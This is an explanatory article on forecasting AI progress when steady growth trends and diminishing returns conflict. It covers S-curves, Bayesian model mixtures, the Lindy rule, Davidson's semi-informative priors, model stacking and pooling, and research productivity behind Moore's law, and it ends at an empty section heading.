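# Forecasting AI progress when steady trends and diminishing returns point different ways

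## Two expectations about technological progress

Technology forecasting means estimating how the cost or performance of a technology will change. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) usually base their estimates on a series of past measurements, such as test scores or the price of computation. One expectation is that a growth rate that has held for years will continue. A competing expectation is that growth will slow, because people make the easy gains first and later gains take more work.

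Many forecasters expect both steady progress and diminishing returns. A forecaster might plot each year's best result on a logarithmic scale, where a constant growth rate appears as a straight line, and find that the points lie almost exactly on one. She might also know from the engineers that this year's improvement took twice as many staff as last year's. She then has reason to expect the trend to continue, but also reason to expect it to slow.

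Each of her expectations is a prior, the probability a person gives a claim before seeing the next evidence. For example, she might give an 80% probability to next year's growth rate matching this year's. The trend prior is the expectation that a measured growth rate will continue. The diminishing-returns prior is the expectation that each further gain will need more effort than the last, so growth will slow unless effort keeps rising. The effort (researchers, money, computing power) is the input, and the gain (lower cost, a higher score) is the output.

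### The shapes of growth

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal period, so small differences in the rate compound quickly. Sood, James and colleagues (2012) point out in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* that a technology that doubles its performance every 18 months improves about 100-fold in ten years, while one that doubles every 12 months improves more than 1,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000, and exponential growth appears as a straight line. Returns diminish when, for example, the first ten points on a test cost $1 million and the next ten cost $10 million.

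An S-curve, also called a sigmoid, starts out exponential, passes an inflection point and flattens towards a ceiling. The share of households that own a new device might go from 1% to 2% to 4% in its first years and from 97% to 98% much later. The commonest version is the logistic curve, which follows the equation

dy/dt = k (1 − y/L) y

where y is the quantity, k the early growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth is practically exponential. As y nears L the bracket shrinks to zero. The inflection point lies at half the ceiling, and by then the percentage growth rate has already fallen to half of k.

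In superexponential growth the doubling time itself keeps shrinking: the first doubling takes 12 months, the second 10.8, the third 9.7.

Four quantities that start at 1 and double in about a year, each on a different one of these curves, run as follows:

| Year | S-curve, ceiling 100 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | Exponential | Superexponential (each doubling 10% quicker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
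| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 10.4 |
| 5 | 24 | 31 | 32 | 96 |
| 7 | 56 | 114 | 128 | about 2,750 |

### Diminishing returns under a steady trend

The forecaster's two beliefs can both be true. Suppose a laboratory multiplies its spending by ten every two years, and each tenfold increase raises its test score by 10 points. It scores 50 with $1 million, 60 with $10 million, 70 with $100 million and 80 with $1 billion. Each extra point costs $0.9 million in the first two years, $9 million in the next two and $90 million in the last two. Returns diminish severely, yet the score rises by a steady 5 points a year.

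In symbols, let output be S = a + b log₁₀(I), where I is the input, and let the input grow tenfold every T years from a starting value I₀. Then

S = a + b log₁₀(I₀) + (b/T) t

which is a straight line in time t with slope b/T. The extra output from one more dollar, b/(I ln 10), falls all the while. The same reasoning covers the straight line on a logarithmic chart. If output doubles with every tenfold increase in input, and input grows tenfold every two years, output doubles every two years, although each doubling costs ten times as much as the one before.

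Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described AI in nearly these terms in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which implies diminishing returns. He also claimed that the economic value of a linear rise in intelligence is superexponential, so he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon. Altman has an interest in making this second claim because OpenAI needs that investment.

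No budget can grow tenfold every two years for long. The laboratory above would spend $10 billion in year eight and $100 trillion in year sixteen, which is close to the world economy's annual output. Its spending growth has to slow well before then. If a tenfold increase then takes six years instead of two, the score gains 10 points every six years, a third of the old pace, but it doesn't plateau. Falling prices also ease the limit, because a laboratory can do more with the same money. Altman estimated that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months.

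A forecaster can therefore fully accept diminishing returns and still extrapolate the trend. She and a forecaster who predicts a slowdown disagree about how long the input can keep growing, whether new methods will replace the exhausted ones, and when the slowdown will come.

### The case for extending the line

Long records of technological performance give some support to the trend prior. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites eleven studies, published between 1965 and 2016, as evidence that individual technologies improve exponentially over the long term. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) reports improvement rates from 3.1% to 65% a year across technological fields, with each field's rate roughly constant over time. At 3.1%, performance doubles in about 23 years, and at 65%, in about 17 months.

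Another argument for the same conclusion is that analysts often fail to see what will drive progress next. When someone points to a rising curve, critics reply that the force behind it has a limit. They might say that engineers can shrink a component only so far, or that companies will run out of good training data. The critics are frequently right about that force, but something else then takes over, and the quantity people care about keeps rising at about the same rate. The long curve is a series of S-curves, each flattening as the next begins to climb.

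Careful analysts keep missing the next curve partly because they can inspect today's method and measure how near its limit is, while its replacement may not exist yet. Eric Drexler's *The Bypass Principle* argues similarly that existing obstacles to the use of AI are concrete and obvious while the ways round them are not, so people tend to expect delay. The methods may also result from something more durable, the search for faster machines, which a list of known methods leaves out. As long as a faster machine earns money, people will look for one, and when one approach stops working they try others. On this view, a forecaster should sometimes trust the trend more than her own account of what drives it, since that account is probably incomplete.

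Stated carefully, the argument is only that forecasters should give some weight to a trend continuing, without assuming that growth will be exactly exponential. It doesn't apply to quantities with an evident limit. For example, a baby that doubles its weight in three months will not keep doubling at that rate until age ten, and an epidemic runs out of people to infect.

Its weak point is timing. Suppose three technologies have ceilings of 10, 100 and 1,000, and each reaches its ceiling five years after the one before. Together they produce a trend of tenfold growth every five years. But if the third arrives ten years after the second reaches its ceiling, output stays at 100 while the extended trend rises to 10,000, and the forecast is too high by a factor of 100. A steady trend requires each new technology to raise the ceiling by a similar factor and arrive after a similar interval, and the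 general observation that something usually turns up doesn't guarantee either.

The airspeed record shows that progress can stop after a series of successful new technologies. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Scott Alexander, 2026), an essay that mostly defends extrapolation, describes three or four generations of engine, from propellers through turbojets to ramjets, each of which improved up to a limit before the next took over. The last reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Nobody had the economic or political will to pay for a successor, and the record has stood since. Lack of demand was as much an obstacle as engineering, so the example counts against the idea that incentives always find another route, since the incentives themselves can run out.

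Long flat stretches are common in less dramatic cases too. Sood and colleagues followed 25 technologies in six markets, including lighting, printers and car batteries, and withheld the latest five years of each record as a test. A model of irregular jumps separated by flat periods predicted those years better than the traditional smooth curves did. Moore's law, the rule that chips double in performance at a fixed interval, did not hold for every technology even within a single market. Some of the flatness arises because they measured the best product on sale, which can stay the same while laboratories make progress. Their finding is also compatible with exponential growth over decades, since jumps and flat periods can average out to a steady growth rate. But a forecast for the next two or three years may fall within a flat period.

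*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney et al., 2009) offers a reason why some fields progress in steps and others do not. It models a technology as a set of interdependent components that designers try to improve. In this model, more complex designs improve more slowly, and the number of bottlenecks in a design determines whether progress is steady or comes in occasional large changes between long periods of stasis. If this is right, a technology's structure is evidence about whether its next S-curve will arrive on schedule.

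### The case for expecting a bend

Nothing physical can grow exponentially forever, and the limits are closer than they seem because repeated multiplication quickly produces enormous numbers. A population of 1,000 people that grows by 0.9% a year would, after 20,000 years, have about as many members as the observable universe has atoms. Practical limits come much sooner. If a film subscription service doubles its sales every year, it soon has nearly the whole market, and its sales can't keep doubling because few households want a second subscription.

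The trend prior has also failed in some cases. World population grew at an accelerating rate until the 1960s. The growth rate then fell, and for about sixty years the population has grown almost linearly, by about a billion people every twelve years. An economist who in 2009 projected Spain's growth from before the financial crisis over the following decade would also have been badly wrong. Anyone who claims that extrapolation has performed well has to name the reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate the success rate, because the rate for computer chips may differ from the rate for populations or national economies.

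So forecasters can safely predict that growth will bend, but the date of the bend is very uncertain. In the table above, the two S-curves have ceilings that differ tenfold, but their values in year three differ by only 6%. Even a forecaster who knew the starting value and the early growth rate exactly would infer a ceiling of 100 from a reading of 7.5 and a ceiling of 1,000 from a reading of 7.9. A reading slightly above 8 would suggest to her that growth was speeding up. Unless she already has a firm view on whether the bend comes soon or late, her forecast will swing with each new reading, even if the readings differ only by ordinary measurement error.

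Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that better data may not be enough to predict an S-curve's ceiling. Early observations reveal a lot about the growth rate k and very little about the ceiling L, and the reverse is true after the inflection point. They construct a family of S-curves that grow exponentially up to half their ceiling and slow down only afterwards. Below that level, even infinitely many perfect measurements could not distinguish a ceiling of 1 from a ceiling of 5. A standard logistic curve avoids this problem only because its equation assumes how growth will slow, and forecasters seldom have grounds for that assumption.

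People who fit S-curves to unfinished growth also tend to place the inflection point too early, close to the present. When Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted the curve as cases accumulated, the estimated inflection date moved forward with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Their best-known historical case is oil production. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world output would peak between 1985 and 2000. Many later authors announced an imminent peak while production kept rising, although everyone agreed that the amount of oil is finite. The researchers picked these failures as illustrations, so the examples show that the mistake happens but not how often.

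Even a visible slowdown can mislead. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spanish COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, when the curve was already bending. The fit gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak, and its 95% range ran from a curve that flattened to one that kept growing exponentially. The peak came around 18 April. Spain had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, one day after the data ended, so the low figure may have been reasonable at the time. In their model, the same early bend can lead either to a peak or to a second, slower exponential. The laboratory whose spending growth slowed matches the second case, because its line bends once and then continues at a lower slope.

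Knowledge of the process behind a trend may show when the trend will bend, even if the curve doesn't. An engineer who understood ramjets could have worked out their top speed before anyone flew that fast. Both camps agree that such knowledge should take priority over any rule of thumb, but they disagree about what to assume without it. Alexander assumes by default that an unexplained trend will last, on average, about as long as it already has. A more sceptical default is that an early bend is slightly more likely, with many exceptions. The choice matters for AI because people understand some of the inputs well, such as the cost of data centres, but have no settled explanation of why more computing power keeps producing better models.

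### Growth that quickens

Neither expectation accounts for the possibility that each step makes the next one easier. Engineers use computers to design better computers, and profits from one generation of a product pay for research on the next. Drexler wrote in *The Bypass Principle* that the use of AI in AI research had begun to drive a loop of this kind. If progress raises its own growth rate, the points on a logarithmic chart curve upwards, and a straight line underestimates future progress.

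Superexponential growth also has to end, and sooner. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times add up to ten years, at which point the formula gives an infinite quantity. Long before then, some input that the feedback loop does not speed up, such as building factories or running physical experiments, would limit growth. Diminishing returns also still apply within a feedback loop. Better tools add to the research effort while the remaining problems get harder, so growth accelerates only where the tools improve faster than the problems get harder.

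## How to combine the two expectations in one forecast

A forecaster who expects both steady growth and diminishing returns has to publish one set of probabilities. She can build a separate model for each expectation and weight the two. She can keep a single trend and give it some chance of breaking each year. Or she can model research effort and the returns to it directly, so that each expectation becomes a number to estimate.

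### Weighting two models

A mixture forecast combines whole probability distributions instead of single best guesses. If the trend model gives an outcome x the probability density p_T(x), the slowing model gives it p_S(x), and the forecaster gives the trend model weight w, the mixture is

p(x) = w p_T(x) + (1 − w) p_S(x)

Suppose the trend model predicts that a technology will improve by 3 doublings a year, and the slowing model predicts 1.5. Each prediction has a standard deviation of 0.75, so about two thirds of results should fall within 0.75 of it. In practice, a forecaster would estimate this spread from the errors of past forecasts. Over one year, the two ranges overlap so much that a mixture giving the models equal weight has one broad hump. Over four years, the models predict 12 and 6 doublings. If the errors in different years are independent, the standard deviation grows with the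 square root of time, to 1.5, and the mixture has two separate humps.

The average of the two predictions, 6 and 12 doublings, is 9, which is the correct mean of the mixture, but neither model makes a result near 9 likely. The mixture gives a 13% chance of a result within half a doubling of 12, the same chance for 6, and less than 4% for 9.

The error gets worse if she draws one bell curve around 9 and keeps the standard deviation of 1.5. That curve gives 12 or more doublings a 2.3% chance, while the mixture gives them a 25% chance. Twelve doublings is a 4,096-fold improvement, so the difference matters a lot to anyone who has to prepare for it.

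Averages also depend on the scale. If one forecast is 6 doublings (64-fold) and the other is 12 (4,096-fold), averaging the doublings gives 9, or 512-fold, but averaging the multiples gives 2,080-fold, or about 11 doublings. The mixture avoids this problem because the probability of passing a given level is the same on either scale.

### How much one result should shift the weights

When a new result arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the models by the likelihood ratio, p_T(x)/p_S(x), which measures how much more probable the result was under one model than under the other. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation σ and means μ_T and μ_S, its logarithm is

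ln LR = (μ_T − μ_S)(x − m)/σ²

where m is the midpoint between the two means. A result at the midpoint leaves the odds alone.

If the technology improves by 2.6 doublings next year, the result is 0.35 above the two forecasts' midpoint of 2.25. Then ln LR = 1.5 × 0.35 / 0.5625 = 0.93, and the likelihood ratio is about 2.5. Even odds become 2.5 to 1, which puts the trend model at about 72%. This shift is smaller than many people would expect from a result so much closer to 3 than to 1.5, because if the slowing model were correct, about one year in 14 would still bring 2.6 doublings or more.

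The ratio depends heavily on how much random variation the forecaster assumes. The same result gives a ratio of about 27 if the assumed standard deviation is 0.4, but only about 1.3 if it is 1.5. A forecaster who underestimates how much results normally vary will become certain far too quickly.

Now replace the slowing model with one in which the bend comes several years from now, so that it predicts 2.7 doublings for next year. The observed 2.6 gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.14 in favour of the late bend, and the trend model slips from 50% to 47%. Starting with all three models at equal weight, the same observation moves them as follows:

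| Model | Prediction for next year | Weight before | Weight after seeing 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 3.0 | 33% | 39% |
| Growth bends now | 1.5 | 33% | 16% |
| Growth bends later | 2.7 | 33% | 45% |

The chance of a bend at some point has dropped only from 67% to 61%, because a strong year is evidence against "bends now" but hardly any evidence against "bends later". If the gap between 3 and 2.7 stayed that small, reaching ten-to-one odds between them would take about 29 years of results on average, compared with just over one year for 3 and 1.5.

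Before the results come in, a forecaster can spread her probability over all the possible dates of a bend in the trend. This guards against both treating each good year as a refutation of diminishing returns, which is the optimist's mistake, and repeatedly announcing that the bend is imminent, which is the sceptic's. Sceptics made that mistake with peak oil and, according to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, United Nations projections made it by showing falling birth rates about to level off.

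### A single trend that may break

The simplest way to spread it is to give a trend that has survived so far a probability h of breaking in the coming year. Its chance of surviving n years is then (1 − h)ⁿ. With h at 10%, growth of 3 doublings a year before the break and 1.5 a year after it, the next four years look like this:

| When the trend breaks | Probability | Doublings over four years |
|---|---|---|
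| Start of year 1 | 10% | 6 |
| Start of year 2 | 9% | 7.5 |
| Start of year 3 | 8.1% | 9 |
| Start of year 4 | 7.3% | 10.5 |
| Not within four years | 65.6% | 12 |

The mean is 10.6 doublings. This forecast is also a mixture, but of five paths instead of two. Each year the trend continues rules out one path and leaves the later ones possible.

The forecaster still needs a value for h. One proposal, known as the Lindy rule or Gott's rule, estimates it from the trend's age alone. It assumes that the forecaster is observing the trend at a random moment in its lifetime. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a version of the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993).

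Let the trend have age a and an unknown total length T. If the moment is random, the fraction a/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend ends within t more years if T is less than a + t, which is the same as a/T being greater than a/(a + t). The probability of that is 1 − a/(a + t), so

P(ends within t years) = t/(a + t)

A trend that has lasted a years has a one-half chance of lasting at least another a years, so its median remaining life equals its present age. The risk that it ends in the next year is roughly 1/a, which falls as the trend gets older.

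Scott Alexander's default for unexplained trends is that they will last about as long again as they already have. He dates the current AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old in 2026, and puts the chance that it lasts less than two more years at 22%. This matches the formula t/(a + t), where a is the trend's age and t is the number of further years: 2/(7 + 2) = 22%. He also says that such a trend will last another seven years "on average", but under this formula seven years is only the median. The mean is infinite because a small share of trends last enormously long. If "about as long again" refers to the mean instead, a related formula with a mean of seven years, 1 − (a/(a + t))², gives a 40% chance that the trend ends within two years.

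The 22% also covers both speedups and slowdowns, because Alexander's rule concerns when a trend changes shape. A forecaster who wants the probability of a slowdown alone has to divide the 22% between the two.

### Objections to the Lindy rule

The answer depends on which start date the forecaster chooses. Alexander mentions 2017 as an alternative to 2019. A forecaster could also start from 1956, when AI was founded as a field, or from 2024, if they decide that the growth rate last changed then.

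| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 70 years | 3% |
| 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% |

The assumption that we are observing at a random moment is also doubtful. Gott would not use the rule at a wedding, because the guests have come to see a marriage begin. With AI, observers may instead be concentrated near the end of the wait. A commenter on the forum post *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* observed that more people become interested in when advanced AI will arrive as it gets closer. If their number grows exponentially, a typical one of them lives about one doubling time before it arrives. Forecasters could also be looking at trends late in their course, since few people extrapolate a curve until it has become impressive.

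The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, rejects the derivation itself, pointing out that the random-moment argument is valid only while the observer doesn't know the trend's age. Once she knows the age, a, the assumption that she is observing at a random moment no longer affects the forecast. The chance of surviving t more years is then Π(a + t)/Π(a), where Π(T) is the probability she gave, before seeing the age, that a trend of this kind lasts at least T years. The Lindy rule follows only if Π(T) is proportional to 1/T, which means that half as many trends reach 20 years as reach 10, half as many reach 40 as reach 20, and so on at every scale. Caves would use the rule only for phenomena with no identifiable time scale. Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, also find faults in the details of Gott's argument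 but defend a weaker claim, that in many circumstances greater age makes a longer future more likely.

Gott's 95% range for how much longer something will last has done well in tests, but it is so wide that a forecaster can learn little from it. *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007) reports on 44 New York plays and musicals that were running on 27 May 1993. Forty had closed, all within the range. The range was also right for 295 (94.55%) of the 312 world leaders whose terms had ended or whose cases Gott counted as decided. But it runs from 1/39 of the present age to 39 times it, which for a seven-year trend means from two months to 273 years.

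Knowing the causes narrows the range a great deal. Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days on Gott's test date, and Gott's rule predicted that he would serve between 3 and 4,953 more. Gott then took into account election dates, the two-term limit and the record of earlier presidents, which narrowed the prediction to between 226 and 2,796 more days. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the test date. For an AI trend, the equivalent of the two-term limit would be a date by which some input, such as money or electricity, can no longer grow at its present rate.

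With data on earlier technological trends, a forecaster could use survival analysis to estimate how the risk of a break changes with a trend's age, which would be better than arguing from randomness. John Q (2007) complained in *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* that philosophers had overlooked this method, which labour economists were already using to study how long spells of unemployment last.

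Even without a sample, she usually has some idea of how long a trend will last before it starts. Davidson's report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Most buildings last much longer, so it would be a mistake to guess that this one will stand for only one more month. If she would have guessed at the outset that such trends have a median life of m years, Davidson's method changes the formula to t/(m + a + t). With m at ten years, the chance that the seven-year trend ends within two more years is 2/19, or about 11%, half of Alexander's figure.

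### Modelling effort and returns

Neither the mixture nor the break model contains a reason for the slowdown. A third approach starts from an equation for research that economists commonly use:

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

A is the level of technology, L the research effort, δ a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is 1, constant effort produces exponential growth. If φ is below 1, a constant growth rate takes ever more effort, and Davidson reports that this case has widespread empirical support. When effort grows at a steady rate n, the technology's growth settles at

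g = n/(1 − φ)

The two expectations are now about different quantities. The diminishing-returns prior is that φ is below 1. If that is true, the trend prior is that n will stay at its current value.

If φ = 0.5 and effort doubles 1.5 times a year, the technology doubles 3 times a year, as in the trend model. If the growth rate of effort then halves, the technology's growth rate gradually falls to 1.5 doublings a year, as in the slowing model. It is 2.1 doublings a year after one year, 1.8 after two and 1.6 after four. The technology improves by about 2.5 doublings in the first year after the cut, so observing 2.6 would be weak evidence about whether the cut had happened. Someone who follows research budgets could foresee the slowdown while the technology was still improving quickly.

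The forecaster gives n and φ probability distributions and works out g for each combination. Different combinations can give the same growth, so a forecaster who has only the output curve can't tell which one applies. For example, output doubles 1.5 times a year if effort doubles 0.75 times a year and φ is 0.5, or if effort doubles 1.5 times a year and φ is 0. Faster funding growth would restore the old pace in the first case, but in the second, effort would have to grow twice as fast as before, which may not be feasible.

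This approach also has a statistical advantage, because the research equation contains the competing models as special cases. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, say they would ideally build one larger model of this kind, and that they weight separate models because the larger one can be hard to construct. The equation's weaknesses are that research effort is hard to measure and that φ may change when a field changes its methods.

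### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Davidson's report shows how to weight several rules and change the weights in light of evidence. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He asked what probability someone should give to AGI by 2036 if she knew only that people had been trying since 1956, that they had put in a certain amount of effort, and that they had not succeeded by the end of 2020.

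He begins with Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating an unknown chance of success from repeated trials. After n failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). After 64 years of research without AGI, it gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the rule would also have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious project.

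His replacement is

P(success on the next trial) = 1/(γ + n/v)

Here 1/γ is the first-trial probability, the chance of success in the first year as estimated before anyone tried. The number v, which he calls virtual successes, determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. He prefers first-trial probabilities between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value, and usually sets v to 1. With v = 1, the chance of success within the next t years is t/(γ − 1 + n + t), which is the adjusted Lindy formula with γ − 1 in place of m. A first-trial probability of 1/300 gives a 16/379, or about 4%, chance of success by 2036.

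Since nobody knows the right first-trial probability, Davidson weights several and updates the weights by how well each rule predicted the failures so far. One of his illustrations starts with equal weight on three:

| First-trial probability | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight before | Weight after | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 12% | 33% | 7% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 61% | 33% | 36% | 9% |
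| 1/1,000 | 94% | 33% | 56% | 1.5% |

Each new weight is the old one multiplied by the figure in the second column, then rescaled so that the three add up to 100%. Updating the weights lowers the forecast from 9.5% to 5.4%, because the most optimistic rule had assigned a high probability to something that did not happen.

Davidson also varied what counts as a trial. Using calendar years, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4%. It rose to 8% when he counted growth in total research effort and to 15% when he counted growth in computing power, because both were increasing fast enough to produce many trials in a few years. The research version builds in diminishing returns because it defines a trial as a 1% increase in all the research done so far, so each trial takes more work than the last. For his overall estimate, he gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of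 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. This produced an estimate of 8%, with 1% and 18% as his low and high estimates.

These numbers are poor guides to the present because they stop at 2020 and Davidson deliberately left out everything AI systems have learned to do, which he lists as a weakness. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the framework in diagrams, called the framework "useless" because research has no clear first trial with a sensible probability. Davidson answers that the trials needn't be literally true, since the distribution they imply over the total time or effort required is what matters. In his tests, the choice of inputs affected the results more than the form of the model did. But he set the most important input using reference classes that he calls weak evidence.

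### Faults that spoil the arithmetic

Even with sound models, a forecaster can count the same evidence several times. Suppose an AI company releases a new model, and five benchmarks, or standard tests, each show an improvement of 2.6 doublings. If she treats the results as independent, she multiplies five likelihood ratios of about 2.5 and gets odds of 106 to 1 for the trend model, or 99%. But all five scores come from the same release. If the benchmarks' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the five scores provide only as much evidence as about 1.2 independent ones, and the odds for the trend model are about 3 to 1, or 75%.

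The same caution applies when forecasting methods agree. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They think this agreement strengthens the evidence for earlier dates, but warn that all the methods share serious limitations. The methods probably also share information. Traders can read the surveys, and surveyed experts see the same model releases as traders, so agreement among the three methods is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

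Another mistake is to choose the reference class after seeing which answer it gives. An analyst can pick computer chips to argue that the trend will continue, or the airspeed record to argue that it will stop. In Davidson's model, raising the first-trial probability from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%, and he could find reference classes to support either end. He lists several classes, derives an estimate from each, and weights them by relevance. This procedure protects against bias only if the analyst fixes the list and the weights before looking at the results.

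The updating rule also contains an assumption that is easy to miss. Bayesian model averaging, the formal name for weighting models by their updated probabilities, gives each model the weight

P(M_k | data) = P(data | M_k) P(M_k) / Σ_j P(data | M_j) P(M_j)

The weights add up to one, so the formula assumes that one of the listed models is true. Yao and colleagues explain that when none of them is true, model averaging eventually puts all its weight on the model closest to the truth. As data accumulate, the forecaster therefore becomes more confident in a false model.

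Suppose growth comes in jumps, and over 20 years there are 12 fast years with 3 doublings each and 8 slow years with 1.5 each. Each fast year multiplies the odds in favor of the trend model by e², about 7.4, and each slow year divides them by the same amount. There are four more fast years than slow ones, so the final odds are about 3,000 to 1. Model averaging therefore gives the trend model 99.97% of the weight, even though its forecast was badly wrong in 8 of the 20 years.

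Stacking handles this case better. It chooses the weights that would have made the combined forecast most accurate, without asking which model is true. In the version that Yao and colleagues recommend, the statistician fits each model with one observation left out, records the probability density it gives to that observation, and repeats this for every observation. The weights are those that maximise

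Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p(y_i | the other data, M_k)

with no weight below zero and a total of one. In the 20-year example, stacking gives the trend model 63% and the slowing model 37%. The resulting forecast expects both fast and slow years, as it should.

Model averaging is also sensitive to how wide the priors on a model's parameters are. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to 100 barely changes the model's predictions but cuts the model's probability by roughly a factor of ten. This matters for models of a slowdown, which have extra parameters such as its date and depth. A forecaster who gives those parameters very wide priors may penalise the model heavily without meaning to.

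Stacking has limits. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, repeats a point that Yao and colleagues concede, that a weighted sum of models cannot reproduce every possible true process. If growth is about to speed up, no weighting of a steady model and a slowing model will predict it. Stacking also bases its weights on how well each model predicted past data, and a trend that has never slowed has no slow years that would give the slowing model weight. For time series, testing the models on a year left out of the middle is also too lenient, because the later years help to predict it. A stricter test predicts each year from earlier data only.

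### Pooling several forecasters

Similar choices arise when the distributions come from different people. Linear pooling takes the weighted sum of their distributions, as in a mixture. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the distributions together, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the result:

Linear: p(x) = Σ w_i p_i(x)

Logarithmic: p(x) ∝ Π p_i(x)^(w_i)

Suppose one forecaster predicts 12 doublings over four years and another predicts 6, both with a standard deviation of 1.5, and we weight them equally. The linear pool is the two-humped mixture from before. The logarithmic pool is a single bell curve centred on 9, also with a standard deviation of 1.5, which is the same curve we got by averaging the point forecasts.

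| | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 12 doublings or more | 25% | 2.3% |
| Chance of 8 to 10 doublings | 9% | 50% |
| Chance of 6 doublings or fewer | 25% | 2.3% |

The choice between a linear and a logarithmic pool depends on why the forecasters disagree. If they share a view of how the technology works but have seen different noisy measurements, the truth plausibly lies between their forecasts, and the logarithmic pool is reasonable. If one believes the trend continues and the other believes it has already broken, at most one is right, and the linear pool is more suitable because it gives weight to both possibilities.

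One advantage of logarithmic pooling is that the forecasters get the same answer whether they update on a new result before or after pooling. With linear pooling, this is true only if they also update the weights by the likelihood ratios above. But in a logarithmic pool, one forecaster can rule out an outcome by giving it zero probability. The result can also depend on how the question is worded. Asked only whether there will be 12 or more doublings, the first forecaster answers 50% and the second 0.003%. Pooling those two answers logarithmically gives 0.6%, while pooling their full curves gives 2.3%. Linear pooling gives 25% either way.

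## Moore's law and the growing research effort behind it

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (the tiny switches that do calculations) on a computer chip doubles about every two years. People who extrapolate trends often cite it because the doubling continued for decades at a nearly constant pace. Over the same period, the research behind it had well-documented diminishing returns. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

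### Dividing growth by effort

The working paper behind the article, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), splits growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity is therefore the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. For chips, the growth rate is 35% a year, equivalent to doubling every two years with continuous compounding (41% with yearly compounding). The economists treated this rate as constant from 1971 onwards. They knew of claims that Moore's law had recently slowed, but a slowdown would have strengthened their result.

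Nobody keeps a headcount of the people who work on chip density, so they started from research spending. They added up the spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, even though firms spent some of it on machines. Without this division, the effort would seem to grow whenever salaries rose. The method also gives less weight to less talented researchers if they earn less.

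By this measure, research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since chip density kept growing at the same rate, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year. At that rate, productivity halves about every ten years, so the industry had to double its research effort that often to keep the same pace. If research productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, the researchers of 2014 would have doubled chip density every 40 days.

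The 18-fold figure depends on which research spending is counted. When the economists counted only the share of each firm's research that matched its share of semiconductor patents, the rise was 8-fold. For Intel alone it was 347-fold, but that mostly reflects the company's own growth, since it was young in 1971 and had only 0.4% of the sector's research spending.

The same data provide an estimate of φ, which describes how past progress affects further progress in the research equation. Bloom and colleagues write β for 1 − φ, and growth settles at the growth rate of research effort divided by β. For chips, β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, which makes φ about 0.8. Each doubling required about 14% more research effort than the one before, and 21 or 22 doublings compound to an 18-fold increase in effort.

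That is a mild form of diminishing returns. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 3.4 for the whole American economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly mainly because the industry went through so many doublings, which its fast-growing research effort made possible. A steep fall in research productivity can therefore indicate rapid progress.

Their other cases mostly point the same way. Research on better corn seed rose 23-fold between 1969 and 2009 while yield growth slowed, so research productivity fell 52-fold. The fall is 12-fold if the research effort also includes work on pesticides and herbicides. By this broader measure, research productivity for cotton rose 1.3% a year. Drug companies' research effort grew 9-fold from 1970 to 2014. New drugs per researcher fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, and were still 5-fold lower in 2014 than in 1970.

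### Whether a doubling is a fair unit

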